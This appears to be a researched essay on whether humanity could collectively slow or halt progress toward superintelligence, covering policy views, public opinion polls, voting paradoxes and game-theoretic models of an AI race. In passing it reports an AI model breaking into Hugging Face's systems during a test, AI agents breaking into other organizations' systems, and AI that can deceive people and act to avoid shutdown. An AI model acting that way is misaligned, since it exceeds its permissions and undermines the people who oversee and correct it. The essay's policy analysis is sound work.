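# Could humanity keep AI under control by collectively choosing to?

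## The claim and the steps it depends on

People build artificial intelligence (AI), and they could decide to build it more slowly, build it differently, or stop. Some writers on AI risk conclude that humanity can take a controlled path to very capable AI if it wants to, and that if things go badly, it will be because of choices particular people made. Others think this does not follow, because companies and states face competition, and wanting to go slowly is of little use to those who expect a rival to go fast.

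Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) is an early defence of the strong view. She was writing for colleagues who feared that AI could end humanity and were ready to try designing a safe machine far more capable than any person, but who dismissed slowing AI down as unrealistic. She thought they were being less ambitious about slowing AI down than about making it safe. She guessed that people "make real choices about technology" and that the economic forces acting on them are weaker than her colleagues supposed.

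Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, holds a milder version of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster and says that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. But in an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". One can evidently believe that choices determine how dangerous AI will be without believing that every choice is open.

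### Restraint, alone and together

The main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance across nearly all intellectual work. Some frontier developers (the companies building the most capable AI models of their time) openly aim to build it. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend, even when it is more capable than they are. If a company built a superintelligence without solving alignment, the result could be loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.

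Restraint means deliberately slowing, limiting or stopping the growth of AI capabilities. Pacing is the gentler kind, which slows capability growth to the speed of safety work. A moratorium is an agreed halt to a defined kind of AI development until stated conditions are met. The best-known call for one is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. The Future of Life Institute published it, along with the reasons for it, in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that lasts until scientists broadly agree that development will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

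The basic reason to restrain AI development is that safety work takes time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes this argument in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* At each stage of development, he argues, people have to make sure that the next stage's systems will not destroy them, and if they run out of time at any stage, they fail. AI systems may come to do most of the alignment research, which would help a great deal, but the amount of time they have for it would still matter.

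Carlsmith distinguishes restraint that one actor can practise alone from restraint that several practise because of some interaction between them, or because an outside body such as a government makes them. He describes two ways of acting alone. A developer can "burn a lead", which means that if it is six months ahead of its rivals, it can spend up to six months on safety without falling behind. Or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind, perhaps because it refuses to risk destroying humanity even if someone else will. But the first option lasts only as long as the lead, and when a cautious company drops out, the companies still racing are as dangerous as before, though any safety research it publishes can still help them.

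Because of these limits, the strong claim has to be about collective restraint. That can mean a law binding every company in a country, a treaty, an international inspectorate, or one coalition forcing limits on everybody else. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about restraint within a country, at least compared with restraint between countries. Governments exist partly to solve problems that private actors will not solve on their own, and a regulator can approve or refuse a new AI system without building any, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making them. No such authority exists between states, and he doubts that a world government would be desirable even if it lowered the risk.

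Advocates of a halt may reject restraint by one country for this reason. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, the campaign group ControlAI calls for a worldwide ban on superintelligence but declines to support a unilateral ban on data centres in the United States.

### Five premises

The claim that humanity could have controlled development if it wanted to is a conditional. Getting from there to a future with aligned AI takes five premises:

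1. Enough people, including those who decide, want to keep AI development under control.
2. That wish can make restraint the best choice for actors who would otherwise race.
3. Institutions can turn the wish into binding rules.
4. Governments can verify and enforce the rules while that is still possible.
5. The time gained yields alignment worth more than the delay costs.

Premise 1 is the "if" in the claim, and premises 2 to 4 are the "could". Someone can therefore accept the conditional and still expect a bad outcome, because they think humanity, or the part of it in charge, does not want control enough. Premise 1 covers "those who decide", so a large majority in an opinion poll does not satisfy it if heads of government and the chief executives of frontier developers want something else.

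Most of the disagreement about rivalry concerns premise 2. A company may sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still lose by slowing down alone, so this wish has to change what is sensible for the company to do, for instance by changing what it expects of its rivals. The hopeful argument is that nobody gains by winning a race to build a truly uncontrollable technology. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, no state has an interest in any actor developing AI that would strip all states of their sovereignty and could extinguish humanity. This removes the incentive to race only if governments believe it. If they think the winner will probably keep control of what it builds, they still have an enormous amount to gain by winning.

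Even if the incentives are right, somebody must still write a rule, define what it forbids and make it bind people who would prefer to ignore it, as premise 3 requires. Premise 4 depends on timing. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that inspectors could monitor advanced AI today because it needs scarce chips from a narrow supply chain and data centres that draw as much power as small cities. He also expects better algorithms and more efficient chips to reduce those needs, possibly within a few years, until nobody can monitor them. If a consensus formed only after that point, it would be too late to enforce it.

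Carlsmith and Miotti hold different versions of premise 5. Carlsmith wants the time mainly for alignment research on actual AI systems. He thinks a good regime of restraint must allow that research and the approval of new systems once they are safe enough, and ideally it would also allow harmless uses in the meantime. Miotti sees no technical way in sight to keep people in control of a superintelligence. He values the delay because people stay alive during it, whether or not the research succeeds. His version is weaker and easier to defend, but while it supports a future without superintelligence, the case for a future with aligned superintelligence would need a stronger premise.

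Each of the five steps can be partly true. Grace criticizes people who think about AI risk as if any force above zero were unlimited. They call a regulation worthless if it would not block every dangerous project, and they dismiss a delay if it cannot last forever. Carlsmith likewise thinks that limited or temporary restraint could make a large difference. So a partial failure at one step, such as one country staying outside a treaty, may reduce the time gained without eliminating it. The amount of time lost depends on who is outside and how close they are to building dangerous AI.

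### Four answers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They think humanity mainly lacks an understanding of this danger. On the book's website, *Can a technology really be stopped?* points out that the United States already slows down new drugs, housing and nuclear power, and that every state licenses hair stylists. Yudkowsky and Soares consider much of this regulation excessive, but say it would be absurd to use the power there and neglect it on a technology that would actually kill us. The ban they want could leave today's chatbots in place. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* says that stopping would not be unrealistic if world leaders came to believe in the danger, though a treaty would still need strict enforcement against any state that disagreed. Miotti,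 who founded ControlAI, also thinks that recognition of the threat is missing, and with it "the political will to act". *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026) considers four men who lead AI companies and speak of a huge risk: Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. Grace asks whether a pause wouldn't happen if they talked it over and decided to pause together. Broadly, these writers think premises 2 to 4 would hold if premise 1 came true among the people who decide, which they think has not happened yet. They accept premise 5 at least in its weaker form.

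Carlsmith agrees that widespread political will is the "first and most central bottleneck", but he expects serious barriers even where the will exists. Other writers think one of those barriers, rivalry between states, is decisive. The R Street Institute (2023), an American think tank, called bans and pauses futile because many nations would never give up capabilities that their adversaries were advancing. An opinion article, Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), also called the Statement on Superintelligence futile. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, or ITIF (2026), replied that a sweeping American ban would give China a strategic advantage and leave the underlying risks in place. The rivalry objection denies premise 2, because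 it holds that each side does better by racing, whatever it would like the world to do. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, also denies premise 4, because he sees little promise that China would abide by an international rule. Premise 1 could still be true, since people may want a slowdown that they cannot get. President Donald Trump, however, does not want collective restraint in the first place. According to Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), he wrote that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and, at the United Nations, rejected any global scheme to control AI. The article, written by a scholar, disputes Trump's reasoning and argues that a slower American industry would slow China's too.

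Amodei thinks this stage of AI development is dangerous enough to require slowing down, but he calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. If he came to believe they couldn't, he writes, Anthropic would stop. Under his plan, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access like an employee's; democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of development together; and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He has since proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with people doing less and less of the work. So Amodei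 accepts premises 2 to 4 for pacing, most firmly among democracies, but denies that they hold for a worldwide halt. He accepts premise 5 for a modest delay but rejects it for a long or open-ended one. His company competes at the frontier and could continue to do so under a policy of pacing, which is a reason to examine his arguments closely but does not refute them.

Others hold positions close to his for different reasons. The AI Futures Project, a research group, holds that people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it permanently, and according to Axios' *First look* (2026) it proposes a delay until 2040. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes that bill as a permanent and unilateral ban, but accepts that a temporary pause, even one of several years, may be necessary. Hal Brands of the American Enterprise Institute argues in *The US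 Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* that if the United States considers pacing, it must get serious about securing restraint from China in return, which makes pacing depend directly on premise 2.

The remaining answer is that the danger does not justify what a ban would sacrifice. *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (ITIF, 2025) argues that calls for a ban rest on "speculation, not evidence", that today's systems are powerful tools rather than autonomous threats, and that a ban would halt scientific progress and weaken the economy and national security. It recommends that governments monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems instead. In response to the 2026 bill, ITIF added that more capable AI could speed up medicine and research and lower costs for families. Even after an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test, Raus wanted to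 enforce existing laws and fill the gaps with narrow new ones. He also objected that no technical, scientific or legal definition says when a model has become superintelligent. This is a problem for premise 3, since a law needs a threshold. *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (Pethokoukis, 2026) traces the calls for a permanent ban to an aversion to the risk and disruption that come with economic dynamism. People who give this answer mainly deny premise 5. If loss of control is improbable, a long delay gives up real benefits for very little. They may want AI to be safe, but premise 1 requires them to want restraint even when it means giving up those benefits, and they do not.

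This last disagreement also affects rivalry. Carlsmith notes that an actor who thinks the danger isn't real may race whatever the others do, and may not even want an agreement under which everyone slows down. He suggests asking such sceptics what they would think of restraint if they came to believe in the risk, and what would change their minds. Some of what looks like a failure to coordinate may be a difference of belief, which a better treaty would not remove.

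## What it means for humanity to want something, and whether it does

Premise 1 requires that enough people, including decision-makers, want to keep AI development under control. Many opinion polls have covered this, but they record what separate people would like, while the claim is about what humanity wants. The kind of wish also affects how much follows from it.

### Four meanings of "humanity wants"

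Someone who says that humanity wants a halt to superintelligence could mean any of these:

- Shared preference: most people would prefer a halt.
- Mutual knowledge: most people would prefer a halt, and they know that most others would too.
- Joint commitment: people have committed themselves together to a halt.
- Authorized decision: a body entitled to act for everyone has decided on a halt.

People can share a preference without ever communicating. Five company heads could each want the whole industry to slow down while believing that the other four prefer to race. They would not learn otherwise by watching each other, since all five keep racing.

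According to its preamble, the *Statement on Superintelligence* aims at "common knowledge" that more and more specialists and well-known people are against rushing to build superintelligence. In game theory, something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. The extra layers matter in practice. Suppose two companies both want to slow down, and each knows that the other wants to, but neither knows that the other knows. Each may then expect its rival to keep racing out of fear, and so keep racing itself.

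The Statement has more than 70,000 signatures, a tiny number next to the population of any large country. The signers' identities are probably more informative than their number. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists Susan Rice, a former US national security official, and the conservative commentator Glenn Beck. A conservative who thought only progressives worry about superintelligence, or a progressive who thought only conservatives do, could learn from that list that people on their own side worry about it too.

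The philosopher Margaret Gilbert illustrates her notion of joint commitment with two people out for a walk. If they are walking together, and don't merely happen to be side by side, one who leaves owes the other an explanation, and the other has standing to complain. On Gilbert's account, people enter such a commitment by openly expressing to each other that they are ready for it, and none of them can cancel it alone. They don't all have to like the goal, so a chief executive who would rather race could still be party to a joint commitment to pause. The people who signed the Statement have called for a prohibition, but they haven't promised each other to stop anything, and most of them have no AI development to stop.

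*Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, is the usual reference on authorized decisions. They argue that a group can be an agent in its own right if it has procedures for forming judgments and goals and can act on them. Companies, courts and states meet these conditions, but humanity so far does not. The United Nations comes closest, but any of the Security Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a binding resolution.

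People can want something in one of these senses but not in another. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten called it extremely or very important that their government keep AI under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) adds that 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. Yet Trump, who holds the office that speaks for the United States abroad, has opposed slowing down, so the United States as a state has not been doing what most Americans want.

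The strong claim is much easier to defend in some of these senses than in others. If a body with the authority to decide and the power to act chose controlled development, it would very likely follow, but only because assuming such a body exists already assumes most of premises 3 and 4. If humanity merely shares a preference, the claim that it could get what it prefers is bold, and people who point to rivalry deny it. The two senses are easy to confuse. For example, someone might cite polls to show that people want control, then apply the principle that whoever wants something and has the means will do it, even though that principle is about a single agent and the polls are about millions of separate people.

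### Majorities that do not add up

Even a perfect poll might not reveal what a group thinks. List and Pettit emphasized a puzzle called the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed in courts with several judges. Suppose people would ban superintelligence now if and only if they believed both that it is near and that it would escape human control. Suppose also that they fall into three blocs of equal size.

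| Bloc | Is it near? | Would it escape control? | Ban it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Believes only that it is near | Yes | No | No |
| Believes only that it would escape | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Everyone in the table is consistent, but two-thirds accept that superintelligence is near, two-thirds accept that it would escape, and two-thirds reject the ban that follows from the two beliefs together. The blocs don't have to be equal for this conflict to arise, as long as none contains half the people. If *a* is the share who believe both, *b* the share who believe only that it is near, and *c* the share who believe only that it would escape, and the three add up to 1, then 1 − *c* accept that it is near, 1 − *b* accept that it would escape, and *a* want the ban. With shares of 45, 30 and 25%, 75% accept that it is near and 70% accept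 that it would escape, but the ban fails because only 45% want it.

The group could vote on the two beliefs and adopt the conclusion that follows, which would impose a ban that most members oppose. Or it could vote on the ban directly and reject it, although most members accept each of the reasons for it. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that any voting rule will sometimes leave gaps or contradictions in the group's judgments if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each person, counts everyone equally and treats all propositions alike. So there may be no fact about what a divided group wants until it has settled on a procedure.

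This is a good reason not to read support for a ban into polls about danger. But the example assumes that people who think superintelligence is distant will oppose a ban, and they need not, since a ban on something decades away would barely affect them today. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarizes the poll that accompanied the Statement, which allows a rough check. In that poll, 49% of Americans expected superhuman AI within five years, while 64% wanted nobody to build it, at least until it was proven safe. Even if everyone in the 49% was also in the 64%, at least 15% of respondents wanted to hold off without expecting superhuman AI within five years. The condition "until it is safe" probably helps, because people with different beliefs about timing can all accept it.

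### Five developers waiting for each other

The discursive dilemma concerns people's judgments. A second puzzle, about their actions, comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model of how crowds come to riot or strike. Each person in the model has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose five AI developers will stop once 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others have stopped, respectively. The developer with threshold 0 stops first, then the one with threshold 1, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all five have stopped. If the first developer's threshold were 1 instead of 0, each developer would be waiting for at least one other to stop. None of them would stop, even though the average threshold would have risen only from 2 to 2.2, a difference that would be hard to detect in a survey of the five companies.

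So we can't infer from the continuing race that developers want to race. A small push may also be enough to stop it. A law that made one developer stop would restart the whole sequence. An agreement to stop simultaneously would also work, because each developer would see four others stopping, which satisfies even the highest threshold. A joint commitment could add this assurance to a shared preference, which is why Grace's question about whether the heads of the AI companies could simply talk it over is a serious one. The five would be in something like a stag hunt, in which each does best to cooperate if the others will.

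The model optimistically assumes that developers can see who has stopped, that those who stop never start again, and that every developer has a threshold the others can meet. If a developer that would never stop replaces the one with threshold 4, the other four still stop. If it replaces the one with threshold 2, only two stop, and the developers with thresholds 3 and 4 keep racing even though their own wishes haven't changed. In reality, developers also care who has stopped, and a company in second place will respond differently to the leader stopping than to a laggard stopping. It is therefore useful to ask a chief executive who says he would welcome a slowdown whose slowdown he would need to see first.

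### Does humanity have to agree on values?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Aligned to whom?*, on their book's website, that people's deep disagreements about how to live need not prevent humanity from collectively wanting something about AI. They separate the question of whether to rush ahead and build superintelligence from the question of what to do with one if people ever learned to build it safely. Only the second requires agreement about values, and they regard it as a trap for now because it makes superintelligence look like a prize and so encourages a race to claim it. For a ban, it is enough that people don't want everyone to die, and there is little dispute about that.

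This seems right if catastrophe is nearly certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. People with incompatible religions can agree to keep a dam from bursting. But for people who put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten, agreeing that extinction is terrible isn't enough. They must also decide what benefits would justify the risk. In the full results of the poll behind the Statement, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 66% of the adults surveyed rated potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 58% rated an end to disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop it. Two people could give identical answers to both questions and still disagree about a ban. People would therefore still have to agree on how safe is safe enough, which depends on their values, but that is far less to settle than what a superintelligence should ultimately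 pursue.

Yudkowsky's answer to the larger question is coherent extrapolated volition, which he proposed in 2004 as a goal for a superintelligence. As *Aligned to whom?* explains it, the AI would look for what people would agree on if they knew more and were more like the people they wish they were. Where their moral disagreements were fundamental, it would fall back on principles they share about how to handle such disagreements. It would extrapolate from all living humans, which Yudkowsky and Soares recommend less as an ideal than as the obvious choice for people with different stakes to agree on.

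The proposal implies another meaning of "humanity wants": what people would want on reflection, whatever they tell pollsters. Yudkowsky and Soares don't use this meaning to argue for a ban, and they call the whole topic a distraction at present. It would be a poor basis for a ban anyway, because nobody can work out what people would want on reflection. Supporters of a ban can say that a better-informed public would demand one, and ITIF can as easily say that the same public would lose its fear.

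There is a little evidence about how knowing more about AI affects what people want. Bryson Gillette quizzed respondents on what AI can already do. Among the high scorers, 72% thought superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety or never be developed, against 49% of the low scorers. This gap may not show that knowledge leads to caution in general. The quiz covered whether AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so a high score partly measures whether someone has heard the alarming news. By contrast, people who called themselves advanced or expert in AI were over-represented among those happy with continued development. What people would want "if they knew more" therefore depends on what they are supposed to know.

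### What Americans answer, and to which question

The number most often quoted in this debate is 64%, from the same poll. It combines the 30% who said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with the 34% who said nobody should develop it until it is shown to be safe and controllable. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Before answering, respondents read that superhuman AI would exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, and that many AI researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They also read that proponents see enormous benefits and critics extreme risks. They then rated lists of benefits and risks.

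Press coverage tended to omit this detail. Fortune (2025) reported that the whole 64% agreed superintelligence should wait until it is provably safe, though almost half of them wanted it never to be developed. It also quoted Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He evidently got this figure by subtracting the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible. But that 95% includes about 11% who were content for companies to build superhuman AI through normal business processes and 16% who were ambivalent, and it is hard to count all of them as opposing a race.

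The poll also had respondents rate several policies one at a time, so nobody had to choose between them. Slow and heavily regulated development won 73% support and an immediate pause 64%. Some respondents evidently supported nearly every policy. Among those who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, and even more supported heavily regulated development, the group's top choice. Since both policies had majority support, some of this group must have endorsed both.

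Earlier polls are consistent with the 64% figure but don't confirm it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll as corroboration, but that poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, which is a different question from whether anyone should build superintelligence. A September 2023 YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, is a closer match. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported that 63% of its 1,118 respondents wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence.

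Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, also argue that the public sees a growing danger, but polls don't show a steady rise in concern. They cite a 2023 YouGov finding that 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. In March 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, YouGov put concern about AI ending the human race at 37%. Worry seems to have grown since then. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 53% in September 2026.

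By that September, AI had become a much larger public issue. AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems, researchers at leading companies were warning of extinction, and Sanders and Casar had announced their bill. Pollsters worded their questions about slowing AI development quite differently. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* describes a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive firm, that asked likely voters about the bill itself. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the American results of a Public First poll for Politico that made people choose between pausing and continuing. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for what US companies should do. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports an earlier poll that asked voters to weigh caution against staying ahead of countries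 like China.

| Survey | Sample and date | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults, 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025 | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 30% never; 34% only once safe; 5% as fast as possible |
| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, 12–15 Dec 2025 | A careful approach, or rapid advance to stay ahead | About 80% careful; 20% rapid |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely voters, Sept 2026 | For or against a temporary pause plus a permanent superintelligence ban | 68% for; 25% against |
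| Public First, in The Blaze | 2,064 adults, 13–15 Sept 2026 | Pause to reduce risks, or continue | 48% pause; 31% continue; 22% don't know |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, released 30 Sept 2026 | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | US adults, published 8 Oct 2026 | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |

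Support for some kind of stop ranges from 30% to 68% across polls, and most of the variation probably comes from the choices each poll offered. Quinnipiac offered "slow down" as an option, and more people chose it than a stop. Data for Progress put a temporary pause and a permanent ban into a single question, so voters who liked only one had to accept or reject both. Public First paired the pause with the idea that AI is already good enough, and more than a fifth of Americans could not decide.

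However the question is worded, hardly anyone wants AI to go faster, and a large majority wants it slower or under firmer rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, a combined 77% wanted US companies to slow down or stop. Overall, the polls show stronger support for pacing than for a moratorium. People also back a ban that comes with a condition for lifting it, but mostly in polls that offered no milder alternative.

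### How much the wish weighs

People give up nothing by telling a pollster that AI should slow down. A few surveys mention a tradeoff. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But the burden of slower development falls on somebody else, unless the respondent is waiting for a medicine that AI might help to find. When Bryson Gillette asked about expert-level AI, which is less powerful than superintelligence, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop it. Asking the same people how many years they would wait for a cure would better test their wish to slow AI down.

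The drawback of slowing AI that American politicians talk about most is falling behind China, and polls on this conflict. Vox reported that in 2023 YouGov worded the argument that America should reach advanced AI before China in five different ways, and most respondents rejected it each time. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026, most Americans said the United States must develop AI faster than China does. Respondents preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. The United States can slow down and stay ahead only if its lead is large enough or China slows down too. Many Americans who want a slowdown may therefore want a collective one without having said so, and if they do, a poll about what "the U.S." or "AI companies" should do leaves out the condition that matters to them.

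It is also unclear how much of the public's worry is about losing control of AI. An ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll in October 2026 asked Americans which consequences of AI carried a high risk. As The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers, 65% that many jobs would be lost, and 33% that humans would go extinct, the lowest figure of all. A third of the population is still a lot of people, but in the Quinnipiac poll 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and only 33% about AI agents acting on their own. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers mattered to about as many people as keeping AI under human control.

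The people who make up the majority for slowing down AI want different things slowed. A truck driver who fears for his job might be satisfied by limits on self-driving trucks, which would do nothing about superintelligence. About two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centres, and the issue has entered the midterm campaigns, but someone can object to a nearby data centre and have no view on the models that run in it. Most of these polls also measure how important people consider AI without measuring how it ranks against their other concerns, so a voter can call human control of AI extremely important and still vote based on food prices.

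Many people want superhuman AI held back but expect it to be developed anyway. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 64% wanted it held back, but 67% thought it would be developed and 23% thought something would prevent it. The Los Angeles Times quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, as saying, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". If enough people think like this, a majority can want restraint and still put very little pressure on anyone. Published polls might help a little by showing people that their view is common, but knowing that others agree isn't in itself a reason to think that the shared view will make a difference.

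The public also disagrees about who should decide, so even if most people favor restraint, there may be no majority for any one body to impose it. Fox News found registered voters split over who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), a January 2026 survey of 1,005 registered voters, 63% lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly. AP-NORC found that about four in ten Americans trust neither party on the issue. Bryson Gillette's respondents ranked international scientific organizations first, but these have no power to stop a company.

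### Beyond the United States

Politico's poll also covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with over 2,000 people in each country. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll, puts support for a pause at 45.1% to 50.8%, depending on the country, and support for continuing at 30.6% to 39.8%. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Support for a pause was a clear plurality but reached a bare majority only in Britain, though Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* describes it as a majority. Digi24 also reports that in several countries most people would accept their own country falling behind in AI if that meant a safer approach. Nearly half of Trump's voters, by contrast, thought the United States should not fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

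Of these countries, only the United States leads at the frontier. China matters more than the others, but the evidence there is thin and looks very different. Zilan Qian's *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems* cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, against fewer than 45% of Americans. A University College London survey, reported in the South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026), found little of the anxiety about work that is common in America. The closest question on restraint comes from a 2024 survey of students at elite Chinese universities, published by the Jamestown Foundation. On a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems, 35% were in favour and 43% against. When YouGov had asked Americans the same question, around 60% were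 in favour. But the Chinese respondents were elite students, and nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of the Chinese public whether it would want superintelligence banned or delayed.

Qian questions this optimism. Tens of millions of Chinese workers lost their jobs when the state restructured its industries in the 1990s, and she argues that this taught people to treat adaptation as the only permissible response to upheaval. The enthusiasm that pollsters record may therefore contain a good deal of fear. Trust in government may also explain the optimism. *Защо Китай не се притеснява от AI апокалипсис?*, a Bulgarian article based on CNN's reporting, cites an Edelman survey in which 86% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, trusted their government to do what is right. People who expect the state to step in when necessary have less reason to demand a slowdown. If either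 explanation is right, Chinese optimism about today's AI products is weak evidence of what people there would think of a technology that their government could not control.

Fear of AI need not lead to restraint either. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about military uses of AI. Contrary to their expectations, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of these uses. The survey does not explain this correlation, but people who think AI is dangerous may want their own side to have it. If so, rising alarm could intensify the rivalry that advocates of restraint hope it will end.

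In China, the Communist Party's opinion is the one that counts for policy. In November 2026, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Four days later, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. Two presidents who can bind their states are much closer to making an authorized decision than survey respondents are, however numerous, but it is not yet clear what, if anything, the two have decided.

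## What kind of coordination problem AI development is

Suppose two governments want superintelligence held back until it is safe. Whether either holds back will depend on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists analyse such situations by listing each side's choices and putting a number, called a payoff, on how much each side values each possible result. A side's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other side does. A pair of choices is an equilibrium when each is a best reply to the other, so neither side would gain by changing its choice alone.

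An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, and a game can have several. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care more about being together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the payoffs don't determine which one they will end up in.

People who think rivalry defeats restraint usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both sides would prefer mutual cooperation. In a stag hunt, each side does best to cooperate if the other will and to defect if the other won't. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria, and cooperation can last without anyone punishing defectors. If AI development is a stag hunt, it is therefore much more plausible that a wish for control can make restraint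 the best choice for actors who would otherwise race (Premise 2).

### The same two rivals in two different games

Carlsmith thinks people too readily assume a prisoner's dilemma, and he gives an example in which you lead one of two rival countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, you expect a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise a world order in which your country has the power. If the rival builds it first, you expect a 60% chance of extinction, and otherwise the rival's order. If neither country rushes, the eventual risk falls to 10%, and the order that follows is somewhere between the two.

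Carlsmith doesn't put values on these outcomes, so the values here are assumed for illustration. Extinction is worth 0 to you, your own order 1, the rival's order 0.5 and a shared order 0.75. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of being first. The rival's leaders see things the same way from their side, so they consider their own country the safer builder.

If both sides restrain themselves, you have a 90% chance of an order worth 0.75, for an expected payoff of 0.675. If only you rush, you have a 50% chance of an order worth 1, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If only your rival rushes, you have a 40% chance of an order worth 0.5, for an expected payoff of 0.2. If both rush, your expected payoff is the average of the last two, 0.35.

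| Your payoff, high danger | Rival restrains | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You restrain | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| You rush | 0.5 | 0.35 |

This is a stag hunt. If the rival restrains itself, you get 0.675 by doing the same and only 0.5 by rushing. If the rival rushes, you get 0.35 by rushing too and only 0.2 by restraining yourself. Your best choice therefore depends on the probability *p* you assign to the rival restraining itself. Restraint is worth 0.675*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), and rushing is worth 0.5*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*). Restraint is better once *p* exceeds 0.15/0.325, or about 46%, so it can be the better choice even if you think the rival is slightly more likely to rush than not.

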